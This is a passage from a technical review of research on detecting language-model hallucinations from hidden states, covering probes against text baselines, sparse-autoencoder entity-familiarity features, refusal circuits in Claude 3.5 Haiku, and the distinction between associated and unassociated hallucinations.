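A probe that works may still be redundant if the text or the model's token probabilities provide the same information. In October 2026, Li, Ma and Wang tested for this redundancy in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They first built a strong baseline without hidden states, using the question, the answer's wording and format, its token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added a hidden-state probe as another input and recorded the change in AUROC on the same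 test items.

Both tasks concern computer security. In the open-ended task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and must give its catalogue identifier. An answer that includes a nonexistent identifier counts as an error. The other task uses multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
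| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

For Llama's multiple-choice answers, the baseline initially included only the text of the chosen option, although the model often wrote an explanation too. Adding that explanation to the baseline reduced the gain to 0.0387. For Qwen's open-ended answers, a better way of extracting hidden states for the identifiers raised the gain to 0.0043. Li, Ma and Wang use these two gains as their headline figures.

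The probe added less where it performed better on its own, because it got many of the same pairs right as the baseline. Suppose the baseline correctly orders 99 of 100 pairs of right and wrong answers, and the probe correctly orders 94. The probe can fix at most one pair, and if it also gets that pair wrong, it may add nothing. A weaker probe that catches errors the baseline misses would improve on the baseline more.

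The gap between 0.004 and 0.039 also exaggerates the difference between the tasks. The hidden states corrected a similar share of wrongly ordered pairs in each, at 14% for the identifiers and 16% to 17% for multiple choice with Llama's explanations included. The identifiers also favour the baseline unusually strongly. For Qwen, the identifier string alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, and the same invented identifier could appear in both training and test data. A baseline can memorise such strings, so we can't tell from this study what hidden states would add for identifiers absent from the detector's training data.

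The choice of baseline matters just as much in document tasks. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trained a probe on one model's hidden states as it processed answers written by other models. On RAGTruth, the probe on a small Qwen model reached an AUROC of 0.879, while asking the same model whether the answer was supported gave only 0.661. But a text classifier trained on the same data scored 0.864. A probe on a larger Qwen model beat the text classifier by only 0.030, although averaging the two detectors raised the AUROC to 0.924, so they must catch partly different errors.

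### More varied training data

Training probes on many datasets is a natural remedy if they rely on the peculiarities of one. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six of their tasks and tested on the seventh, however, performance was still well below that of a probe trained on the seventh. Replacing the linear probe with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing between them was no better. Training on all seven tasks at once came close to the specialised probes, but requires labels from the task in question.

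Ying and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. The probes failed, scoring about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user and when it was instructed to act as a dishonest person, which made true statements a violation of its instructions. A probe trained on all the material together did well in every case. They conclude that a general direction exists but that narrow training data fail to isolate it.

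The transfer among the five kinds of statement supports that conclusion. The joint training is weaker support, because a probe with thousands of dimensions can combine several narrow directions and perform well on each task it was trained on. Only a test on a new kind of lie could settle the matter. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, but they retrained whole models to answer "did you lie?" instead of fitting probes. AUROC reached 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. Combining more datasets didn't help.

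The amount of training data seems to matter less than which correlations the data break. The DolusChat probe had by far the largest training set in the stress test, with almost 130,000 responses, but scored 0.03 on compliance. The new probe, trained on simpler data that separate truth from obedience, did far better, though this approach works only for confounders that someone has thought of.

### Other languages

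If a detector still works on translated text, English wording is unlikely to explain its signal. Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, translated two English benchmarks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested a detector that tracks hidden states across layers. On HaluEval with Mistral-7B, its AUROC was 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bangla and 0.785 in Amharic. The decline roughly matches how well the model probably knows each language.

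These scores are limited evidence of transfer because they don't distinguish a detector trained only on English from one also trained on the translations. In addition, the second benchmark took its right answers from the dataset and its wrong ones from a small language model, and any difference in style between them can remain after translation.

HaluEval has a similar flaw. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) scored 0.98 on it with a measure of word overlap that uses no hidden states, although the measure compares the false answer with the correct one, which no deployed detector could do. The drop in their own probe's score, from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely, is stronger evidence of the flaw. The multilingual scores may therefore reflect quirks of the benchmark that remain after translation.

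### Detectors for one known use

Some users don't need a detector that works on new tasks. A company whose system answers questions from its own documents could train a detector on just that task. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend narrowing the target in this way and precisely defining the error to detect, rather than trying to detect "hallucination" in general.

Rathmayr and colleagues' results support the idea. Their probes, trained on 15,090 labelled answers, scored 0.86 to 0.88 on data-to-text, 0.86 to 0.87 on question answering and 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries, so recognising the task can't account for the overall score. Leaving out one of the six models that wrote the training answers lowered the score by about 0.02. Such probes may need many labelled answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained supervised probes on only 400 RAGTruth answers, and these scored 0.46 and 0.47, though they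 also used different layers and a compressed model.

Even a narrow detector depends on conditions staying the same. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe fell from an F1 score of 0.76 to 0.40 on answers from the two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of cases, with its threshold kept at 0.5. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The operator could reset the threshold, but only after noticing the change and labelling new answers.

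Azizian and colleagues tested a more cautious way to set a probe's threshold for an unfamiliar task. The goal was to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers as correct. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Calibrating the threshold across several known tasks cut the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

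## Features and circuits that mark known and unknown names

A probe's single score can reflect obedience, wording or the type of task as well as truth. Some researchers instead break hidden states into many smaller components and look for ones that indicate something specific, such as whether the model can recall anything about a name. They can then change those components and trace the effect on the answer.

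### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ + b.

Each direction d is a feature, and f(x) is its activation, which is zero for most features on any one token. The directions and the offset b stay fixed after training. The list is much longer than the hidden state itself, for example 49,152 features for hidden states of 768 numbers. To find the activations, a typical autoencoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds an offset and sets every result below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

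‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features),

where x̂ is the reconstructed hidden state and λ sets the price of each active feature. Some versions penalise the sum of the activations instead of their number.

Suppose the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (3, 4). The autoencoder could reconstruct this state exactly as three times the first direction plus four times the second, or as five times the third. Training favours the latter because it needs only one feature. If that feature is active mainly on text about basketball, a researcher will call it a basketball feature, but the label is an interpretation. Real reconstructions, unlike this one, leave out part of the hidden state.

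Since the reconstruction is a sum, raising a feature's activation amounts to steering with its direction.

### How a model recalls a fact

To complete "LeBron James plays the sport of", a model has to get from a name to a fact about the person. Mor Geva and colleagues described in 2023 how transformers do this, and other groups have found similar steps. First, the early layers combine the tokens of the name at its last token, "James", and add information associated with the person. Attention then moves information from "James" to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. In the upper layers, the model extracts the attribute needed to complete the sentence, here basketball. The last two steps overlap because some attention heads select particular attributes as they move them.

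With an unfamiliar name, the early layers have little to add, but the model still has to produce a next word.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish known from unknown names at the name's last token. They collected the names of nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right, counted it as unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They accepted some mislabelling, since a model can correctly guess an attribute of a name it has never encountered.

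For each feature they then computed a separation score:

s = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active.

An unknown-entity feature's score is the share of unknown names on which it is active minus the share of known names, so a feature active on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. For known-entity features, the subtraction is reversed. To find general features, the researchers ranked each one by its lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that scored 0.75 for players but had its lowest score, 0.30, for songs would be ranked by the 0.30. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The top unknown-entity feature was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on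 altered titles such as "20 Angry Men".

As a check, the researchers tested the models on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The test included Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had found similar features.

| Share of songs on which it is active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

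The difference is in the expected direction, but the unknown-entity feature failed to activate on almost half of the songs in both Gemma models. In Gemma 2 2B, both features were inactive on at least 41% of the titles. New songs often reuse old titles or common phrases, which may explain many of the misses. Whatever the cause, an inactive unknown-entity feature is poor evidence that a model knows a song.

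Ferrando and colleagues also considered whether the features merely track how predictable a token is, since "Jordan" is easy to predict after "Michael". They argue against this explanation because the correlation between activation and predictability never exceeded 0.07 over ordinary web text. But a rarely active feature is unlikely to correlate strongly with a quantity that varies across all tokens. The known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on 0.6% of tokens and had a correlation of 0.067. If the feature were simply on or off, this correlation would mean that the tokens where it is active are nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. Predictability therefore remains a plausible partial explanation of the known-entity feature, though it is less plausible for the unknown-entity feature, whose correlation was zero.

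### Steering a model into refusing or inventing

The next experiments used the chat versions of the models, which companies train to decline some questions they can't answer. On 100 questions about unknown names, boosting the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time, across all four entity types. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to the feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Boosting the known-entity feature led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss, but overall it reduced refusals only slightly, and in Llama it didn't reduce them at all.

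The autoencoders were trained on the base models, before any chat training. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training reuses an existing mechanism for recognising names instead of building a new one for refusals. However, the steering was strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, and its effects were somewhat erratic. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered Gemma 2 2B answered Berlin. At a steering strength of 400 it answered that it could find no information about him, at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 600 it again declined to give a birthplace.

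A newer model gave a clearer result in both directions. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered Gemma-4-12B with the difference between its average hidden states for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known Polish athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way reduced refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent false biographies instead. Random directions of the same length never caused a refusal in Polish and mostly produced broken text, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the effect, although other meaningful directions might work equally well. Each group had only 42 names, and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same names used to compute it.

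### The effect on attention

To learn how their features act on recall, Ferrando and colleagues first located the attention heads that carry attributes. They copied hidden states and head outputs from a prompt with a known name into a run with an unknown name, and measured how far the prediction shifted towards the known name's attribute. Two Gemma 2 2B heads, in layers 18 and 20, mattered for all four entity types. For the NBA player Kawhi Leonard, their outputs favoured words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "basketball".

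These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Boosting the unknown-entity feature reduced that weight even for known names, while boosting the known-entity feature increased it for unknown ones. The researchers compared the average change across later heads with the change from each of ten random features. The known-entity feature had a significantly larger effect in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models and in seven for Llama. The unknown-entity feature had a significantly larger effect in nine comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all ten for Llama, but in only one for Gemma 2 9B, where the next-best unknown-entity feature had a significantly larger effect in nine.

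The features may therefore control how much information about a subject reaches the end of the sentence. An unfamiliar name would then affect the answer in two ways, because the early layers add little information and the later heads collect less of it.

### Features that predict wrong answers

Hallucinations occur when a model answers instead of refusing, so Ferrando and colleagues removed all refusals from the data for Gemma 2B IT, an earlier chat model, and searched for features that differed between correct and wrong answers. They measured activations at a chat-format token between the question and the answer. For each feature, they computed a t-statistic, which is the difference between its average activation on correct and wrong answers relative to the variation within each group. They kept the feature with the highest minimum t-statistic across types.

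On new questions, this single feature separated wrong from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.732. The test left out basketball players because the model refused nearly all questions about them. The score also counts wrong answers about unknown names, so it doesn't show how well the feature detects a missing fact about a familiar name. In ordinary text, the feature was active on passages about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. This makes the feature easier to interpret than a probe's weights, though it is less accurate than the best probes for invented entities.

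### The default refusal circuit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a more complete pathway in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate the computation of a network's feed-forward layers. They then built attribution graphs from the transcoder features to estimate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the activation of other features and the scores of possible next words.

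When asked to name, in one word, the sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised that it had no definitive record of such a person. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In the graph for the refusal, features for sport promoted the names of sports, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features active in all kinds of chat prompts switch on this group, so refusal appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group further.

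Features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly:

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Boost known-answer features | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
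| Michael Jordan's sport | Inhibit known-answer features | Haiku sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Boost unfamiliar-name features | Not enough to cause a refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Boost known-answer features | Haiku hallucinates instead of declining |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit known-answer features | Haiku eventually declines instead of hallucinating |

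Andrej Karpathy is a much better-known researcher than Josh Batson. Without any intervention, Haiku declined to name a paper by Batson, but for Karpathy it named a famous image recognition paper by other people. Some of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. The researchers think the familiar name suppressed the default refusal even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers. Once it had started to answer, a well-known paper from his field was a plausible guess.

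The failed intervention on Jordan's prompt leaves a gap in the account, because unfamiliar-name features should promote refusal. The interventions that worked needed activations well above those in the original prompts. The Anthropic researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their graphs don't explain why attention heads focus on particular tokens, and Ferrando and colleagues found that the entity features affect that focus. The Karpathy case is a single example, so it can't show how many of Haiku's hallucinations arise this way.

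### Names in Arabic and Polish

Most of this evidence is from English. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a small comparison with Arabic in the base version of that model. The post reports 4,697 transcoder features that were active for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not for the same sentence about Michael Batkin. Adding these features to the Batkin sentence at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top prediction. At five times their normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6%.

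In Arabic, a similar intervention raised the probability of the word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28.0% at normal strength but cut it to 5.2% at double strength. The results in both languages are weak evidence about name recognition. The added features may include some that represent basketball itself, in which case the intervention transfers Jordan's sport to Batkin. Removing all 4,697 features from the English Jordan sentence reduced the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, roughly as much as removing the same number of random features. The Arabic word for "ball" also begins the names of both football and basketball, so a higher probability for it doesn't show which sport became more likely.

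Brzezinka used probes instead of individual features but tested far more names. When the Polish names stayed the same and the question switched between Polish and English, in either direction, the probes retained 96% to 101% of their AUROC. When the names were also new to the probes, they retained 98% to 100% in four Bielik models, which Polish developers trained with a focus on Polish, but only 74% to 93% in two Gemma models. The familiarity signal therefore does not depend on the wording of the question, at least in Bielik. These tests do not show whether it survives a change in the name itself, for instance from Warszawa to Warsaw.

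### Features that noise activates

Meaningful features can be active even when the input contains nothing to recognise. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, ran 1.3 million images of random noise through CLIP, a vision network trained to match images with captions, and trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states. For each feature in a sample, they then found the 16 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated it most. For many features, these photographs had closely related labels, even though the autoencoders had been trained only on hidden states from noise.

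CLIP places related images close together, so even an arbitrary direction might have similar photographs at its extreme. A steering test provides stronger evidence. For some features, adding the direction to CLIP's hidden states changed its label for all 32 unrelated photographs to the one associated with the feature. Scrambled inputs also activated more features than intact ones. Shuffling image patches added up to 38 active features on average, and shuffling words added up to 81 in a small language model. Suresh and colleagues conclude that transformers impose familiar concepts on inputs that lack structure.

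Their hallucination test used a different model, Gemma 2B-IT, and ordinary text. The model summarised 1,006 articles, and an automatic rater scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (fully hallucinated). The researchers then fitted a linear model to predict this score from each feature's highest activation over the article's tokens. At layer 11 of 18, the linear model explained 27% of the variation in scores for new articles and correctly classified 73% of summaries as above or below the median, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers measured the activations on the article, before Gemma wrote its summary, so they may reflect the article's topic or its length, since a longer text has more chances to produce a high maximum.

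Setting the ten most predictive features to zero lowered the average score of the worst quarter of summaries, those with the highest scores, from 0.91 to 0.72. Because the researchers chose this quarter for its high scores, almost any change to the summaries could lower the average. Isolating the effect of these features would require a comparison with setting ten random features to zero. *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, an announcement from the researchers' institute, Mila, describes a method to "detect and eliminate hallucinations", but an average score of 0.72 is far from elimination. The experiment also does not show that the features activated by noise in CLIP are the kind that cause unfaithful summaries in Gemma.

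### Recognising a name and knowing the fact

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that their features may reflect a form of self-knowledge, specific to recalling facts about names. But the labels used to find the features apply to a whole name, while a question concerns a single fact. A feature at the name often can't reflect which fact is needed, because attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens. The hidden state at "James" is therefore identical in "LeBron James was born in" and "LeBron James once lent money to". If the model knows his birthplace but nothing about any loans, that difference can only appear at later tokens.

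Recognition and knowledge also develop separately. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked the four Bielik models to describe 42 famous Polish athletes in one sentence each, and sampled five answers for each athlete. A model got an athlete right only if all five answers passed. Strict grading penalised some answers for being cut off, while lenient grading allowed omissions but not invented achievements.

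| Model size (parameters) | Probe AUROC, famous vs invented names | Athletes correct, strict | Athletes correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's hidden states separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, yet the model rarely described a famous athlete without an error. Probes separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, so the odd spelling of invented names doesn't explain the result. The probes were much worse at separating correct from wrong answers about the famous athletes, scoring between 0.58 and 0.93 in tests with at least eight athletes in each group. Even the high scores are doubtful with so few names, since shuffled labels produced 0.82 in one of these tests.

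Familiarity can also be a matter of degree. In Brzezinka's larger study, the probe score of the 11-billion-parameter Bielik had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with views of a subject's Polish Wikipedia page. For the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the correlation was at most 0.11. Further training on Polish text raised it from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. In these models, the signal partly measures how much text about a name was in the training data, which makes a correct answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

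A model can also have the signal and still almost never decline to answer. Brzezinka found that the Bielik models refused twice and hedged once across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. For names at least, these models clearly guess despite an internal sign of unfamiliarity. Gemma-4-12B does refuse, but not on the basis of familiarity alone. It declined 52% to 64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time for cities. Brzezinka attributes the difference to a separate caution about biographies.

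## Whether the signal tracks truth or recall

The difference between recognising a name and knowing a fact also matters for probes trained on right and wrong answers. Models make more errors on obscure subjects, about which they have little to recall. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the model is drawing on something it learned about the subject, without detecting whether the answer is true. To tell whether a probe tracks recall or truth, researchers need cases in which a model recalls something about the subject and is still wrong.

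### One association behind a true and a false answer

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a case with Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training data. It treats "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as true and "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" as false. Obama actually taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere, but the argument also works with "taught". A model that relies on the association will complete both sentences with "Chicago". Both times, the early layers add information to the name and attention carries it to the end of the sentence, so the internal process may be nearly the same for the true statement and the false one.

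A model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston might output that she was born in Portland only because Portland is a plausible city. Cheang and colleagues call this error an unassociated hallucination and the Chicago error an associated hallucination. If hidden states reflect truth, they should differ between correct answers and both kinds of error, but if they reflect recall, they should look similar for correct answers and associated hallucinations.

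### Sorting errors by their reliance on the name

The experiments used people from Wikidata and asked for their father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so the Obama example is only an illustration. For each wrong answer, the researchers ran the model again with attention to the name's tokens blocked. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities before (P) and after (Q) the change, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

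JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2.

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a model is choosing between two cities. If blocking the name cuts the probability of Chicago from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.53. If it cuts the probability of Portland from 0.5 to 0.4, the divergence is 0.007. Cheang and colleagues labelled an error as associated if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers.

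| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. These shares may be too low, because an error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does. Some of the "unassociated" errors probably draw on weaker learned associations. The rule is also more likely to count confident errors, because blocking attention to the subject changes little when the model already spreads its probability over many common names.

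### Detection, refusal and popularity

The researchers trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of one kind. They also tested simpler measures that need no access to hidden states. The AUROC figures for LLaMA-3-8B were:

| Detector | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden states at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
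| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Popularity here means monthly Wikipedia page views, which use no information from inside the network. Page views still detect unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes do, so much of the probes' success may come from the obscurity of the subjects. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) similarly finds that, in many benchmarks, the question alone predicts much of the label, and the model's own state adds substantially less than earlier work reported. However, Brzezinka found that a familiarity probe still helped to predict errors after controlling for page views and subject area.

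Associated hallucinations mostly concern well-known people. For the least popular group of subjects, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most popular group, the figures were 34% and 14%, so the associated share of hallucinations rose from about 1% to 29%. Cheang and colleagues warn that associated hallucinations may be common in practice, since people often ask about famous subjects, though unassociated ones were more than twice as common even in the most popular group.

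The difference also affects refusal training, which teaches a model to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated hallucinations, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it treated associated hallucinations much like correct answers. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. According to Cheang and colleagues, this is because the hidden states of unassociated hallucinations cluster together, so the model can learn one pattern that covers them, while those of associated hallucinations are spread among the states of correct answers.

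### How much the labels build in

Part of this evidence is circular, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge. They used attention to the name to define associated hallucinations, so these would be expected to resemble correct answers when that attention is blocked or measured. For independent support, they also corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token. Both changes strongly affected correct answers and associated hallucinations but had much less effect on unassociated hallucinations.

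This support is less independent than it looks, because a corrupted name can influence the answer only through attention, the route the labels already measure. The size of the hidden states at the name is better evidence, because processing at later tokens doesn't affect it. Compared with correct answers, the size was almost the same for associated hallucinations and about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated ones. This is consistent with the model having learned more about the subjects of associated hallucinations.

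The labels also lower the detection scores, because selecting errors that rely heavily on the name removes much of the difference that a recall detector could use. This makes the comparison a useful test of whether anything else in the hidden states relates to truth. The AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) and Mistral's score of 0.63 (0.61 to 0.65) are too low for a practical detector but clearly above 0.5. They may understate the signal, because the last-token probe used only the final layer and each probe had only 2,000 training examples.

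The results therefore don't support the strongest form of the claim, that models do not encode truthfulness in their internal states at all. An early version of the paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), drew that conclusion. In the version published in July 2026, Cheang and colleagues write that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, which fits the results much better.

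### Planted correlations

It is hard to know which associations a model has learned from real training data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) solved this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* by planting their own associations. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city, university and employer, and linked surnames to particular attributes. Each person received the attribute linked to their surname with probability ρ, and a random one otherwise. If ρ were 0.9 and there were 100 possible cities, about 90% of the people called Howell would have the same birth city.

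The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on descriptions of 10,000 of these people. They asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and 2,000 new people, created by changing the middle names. The detectors had to separate the two groups using token probabilities, attention or linear probes on hidden states. Some did well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most were unreliable at 0.9. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented facts to an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B.

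As ρ increased, models trained to refuse declined fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. Almost all of the lost accuracy came from unnecessary refusals, so the models had become worse at telling known people from unknown ones. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million, but this is weak evidence about scale because both are tiny by current standards.

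This experiment tests where an answer comes from more than whether it is true. At ρ = 0.9, a guess based on the surname would be right about 90% of the time for a new person from the same population. Wang and colleagues count the guess as a hallucination because the model has never encountered the person, but high confidence in it is reasonable. The detectors failed to distinguish a remembered birthplace from an inferred one.

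Their mathematical result has the same limitation. It concerns a simplified setting in which certain inputs have the same label 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, models that fit all their training data and still generalise well become confident about new inputs of this type. A detector that flags only predictions with confidence below a fixed threshold therefore won't flag these inputs if the threshold is below 0.98. But those confident predictions are correct 99% of the time, and the theorem doesn't cover probes on hidden states.

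A further test, using real models and SimpleQA questions, measures truth more directly because it counts an answer as a hallucination only if it disagrees with the reference answer. Wang and colleagues measured the association between question and answer as the number of Wikipedia articles that mention the entities in both, divided by the number that mention those in either. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector, including the linear probes, got worse as this association increased. In the group with the strongest association, out of five, most detectors were barely better than guessing.

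In one example, the model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. The model appears to have relied on the association with her profession instead of recalling the fact about her.

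### Errors that a model repeats

Another way to find errors that resemble knowledge is to look for wrong answers that a model gives every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if they all agreed with the original answer. Semantic entropy scored 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, which is almost true by definition because it measures disagreement between samples. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied between samples.

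Tan and colleagues' probes did clearly better than those of Cheang and colleagues did on associated hallucinations. Repeated errors and associated hallucinations overlap only partly, since a model can repeat an answer without relying heavily on the name. Tan and colleagues also took the hidden state from the best layer, after the model had written its answer. Their results suggest that repetition alone doesn't make an error undetectable.

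Adding the hidden states of a second model that processed the same question and answer raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.93. Part of the reason may be that models tend to differ in the errors they make consistently. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. In a test on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave no weight to the smaller model's probe. The second model therefore seems to check the answers against a larger store of facts, so its success is weak evidence about whether the first model contains any trace of confabulation.

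Whether a model's hidden states can reveal an error also depends on what it has learned. If it has learned only a misconception, nothing inside it contradicts the wrong answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for the opposite case, in which a model consistently answers a direct question correctly but gets it wrong when the prompt changes. Steering reduced these hallucinations by up to 22%, compared with less than 8% for questions the model had consistently failed. The model made some errors with high certainty even on questions it could answer correctly. Confidence can't expose such an error, but a probe might, because the hidden states may still contain the correct answer.

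In some examples from Orgad and colleagues' *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, a probe picked the right answer even though Mistral-7B-Instruct gave it only occasionally in 30 samples. A probe that tracked only the model's strongest association should have preferred the usual wrong answer, so these cases fit the possibility that the probe tracks something more. The examples were selected, though, so they don't show how often this happens.

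### Two pathways

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, propose that the signal comes from two pathways. In the question-anchored pathway, the probe depends on information that flows from the question to the answer, while in the answer-anchored pathway it relies on the answer itself. They studied 12 models on four question-answering datasets.

To separate the pathways, they trained a probe on hidden states at a given layer, then blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", in every layer up to that one. If the probe's classification flipped between sound and hallucinated, they labelled the answer question-anchored. Otherwise, they labelled it answer-anchored. Blocking random words in the question had much less effect, so the effect depends on the key words.

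They ran two further tests:

- **Patching:** They took correct answers and replaced the subject of the question with the subject of another question. If "Ohio" replaces "South Carolina", the answer "Columbia" becomes false. The probe's verdict changed far more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones.
- **Answer only:** They removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's estimates changed substantially for question-anchored answers but hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

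Patching provides evidence that the answer-anchored signal doesn't track truth. Whether "Columbia" is correct depends on the question, so a signal that stays the same when the question changes can't be tracking correctness. It may instead reflect how plausible or familiar the answer looks. Answers that restate the question, such as "The telephone was invented by Thomas Edison", are an exception because a probe could judge them without seeing the question.

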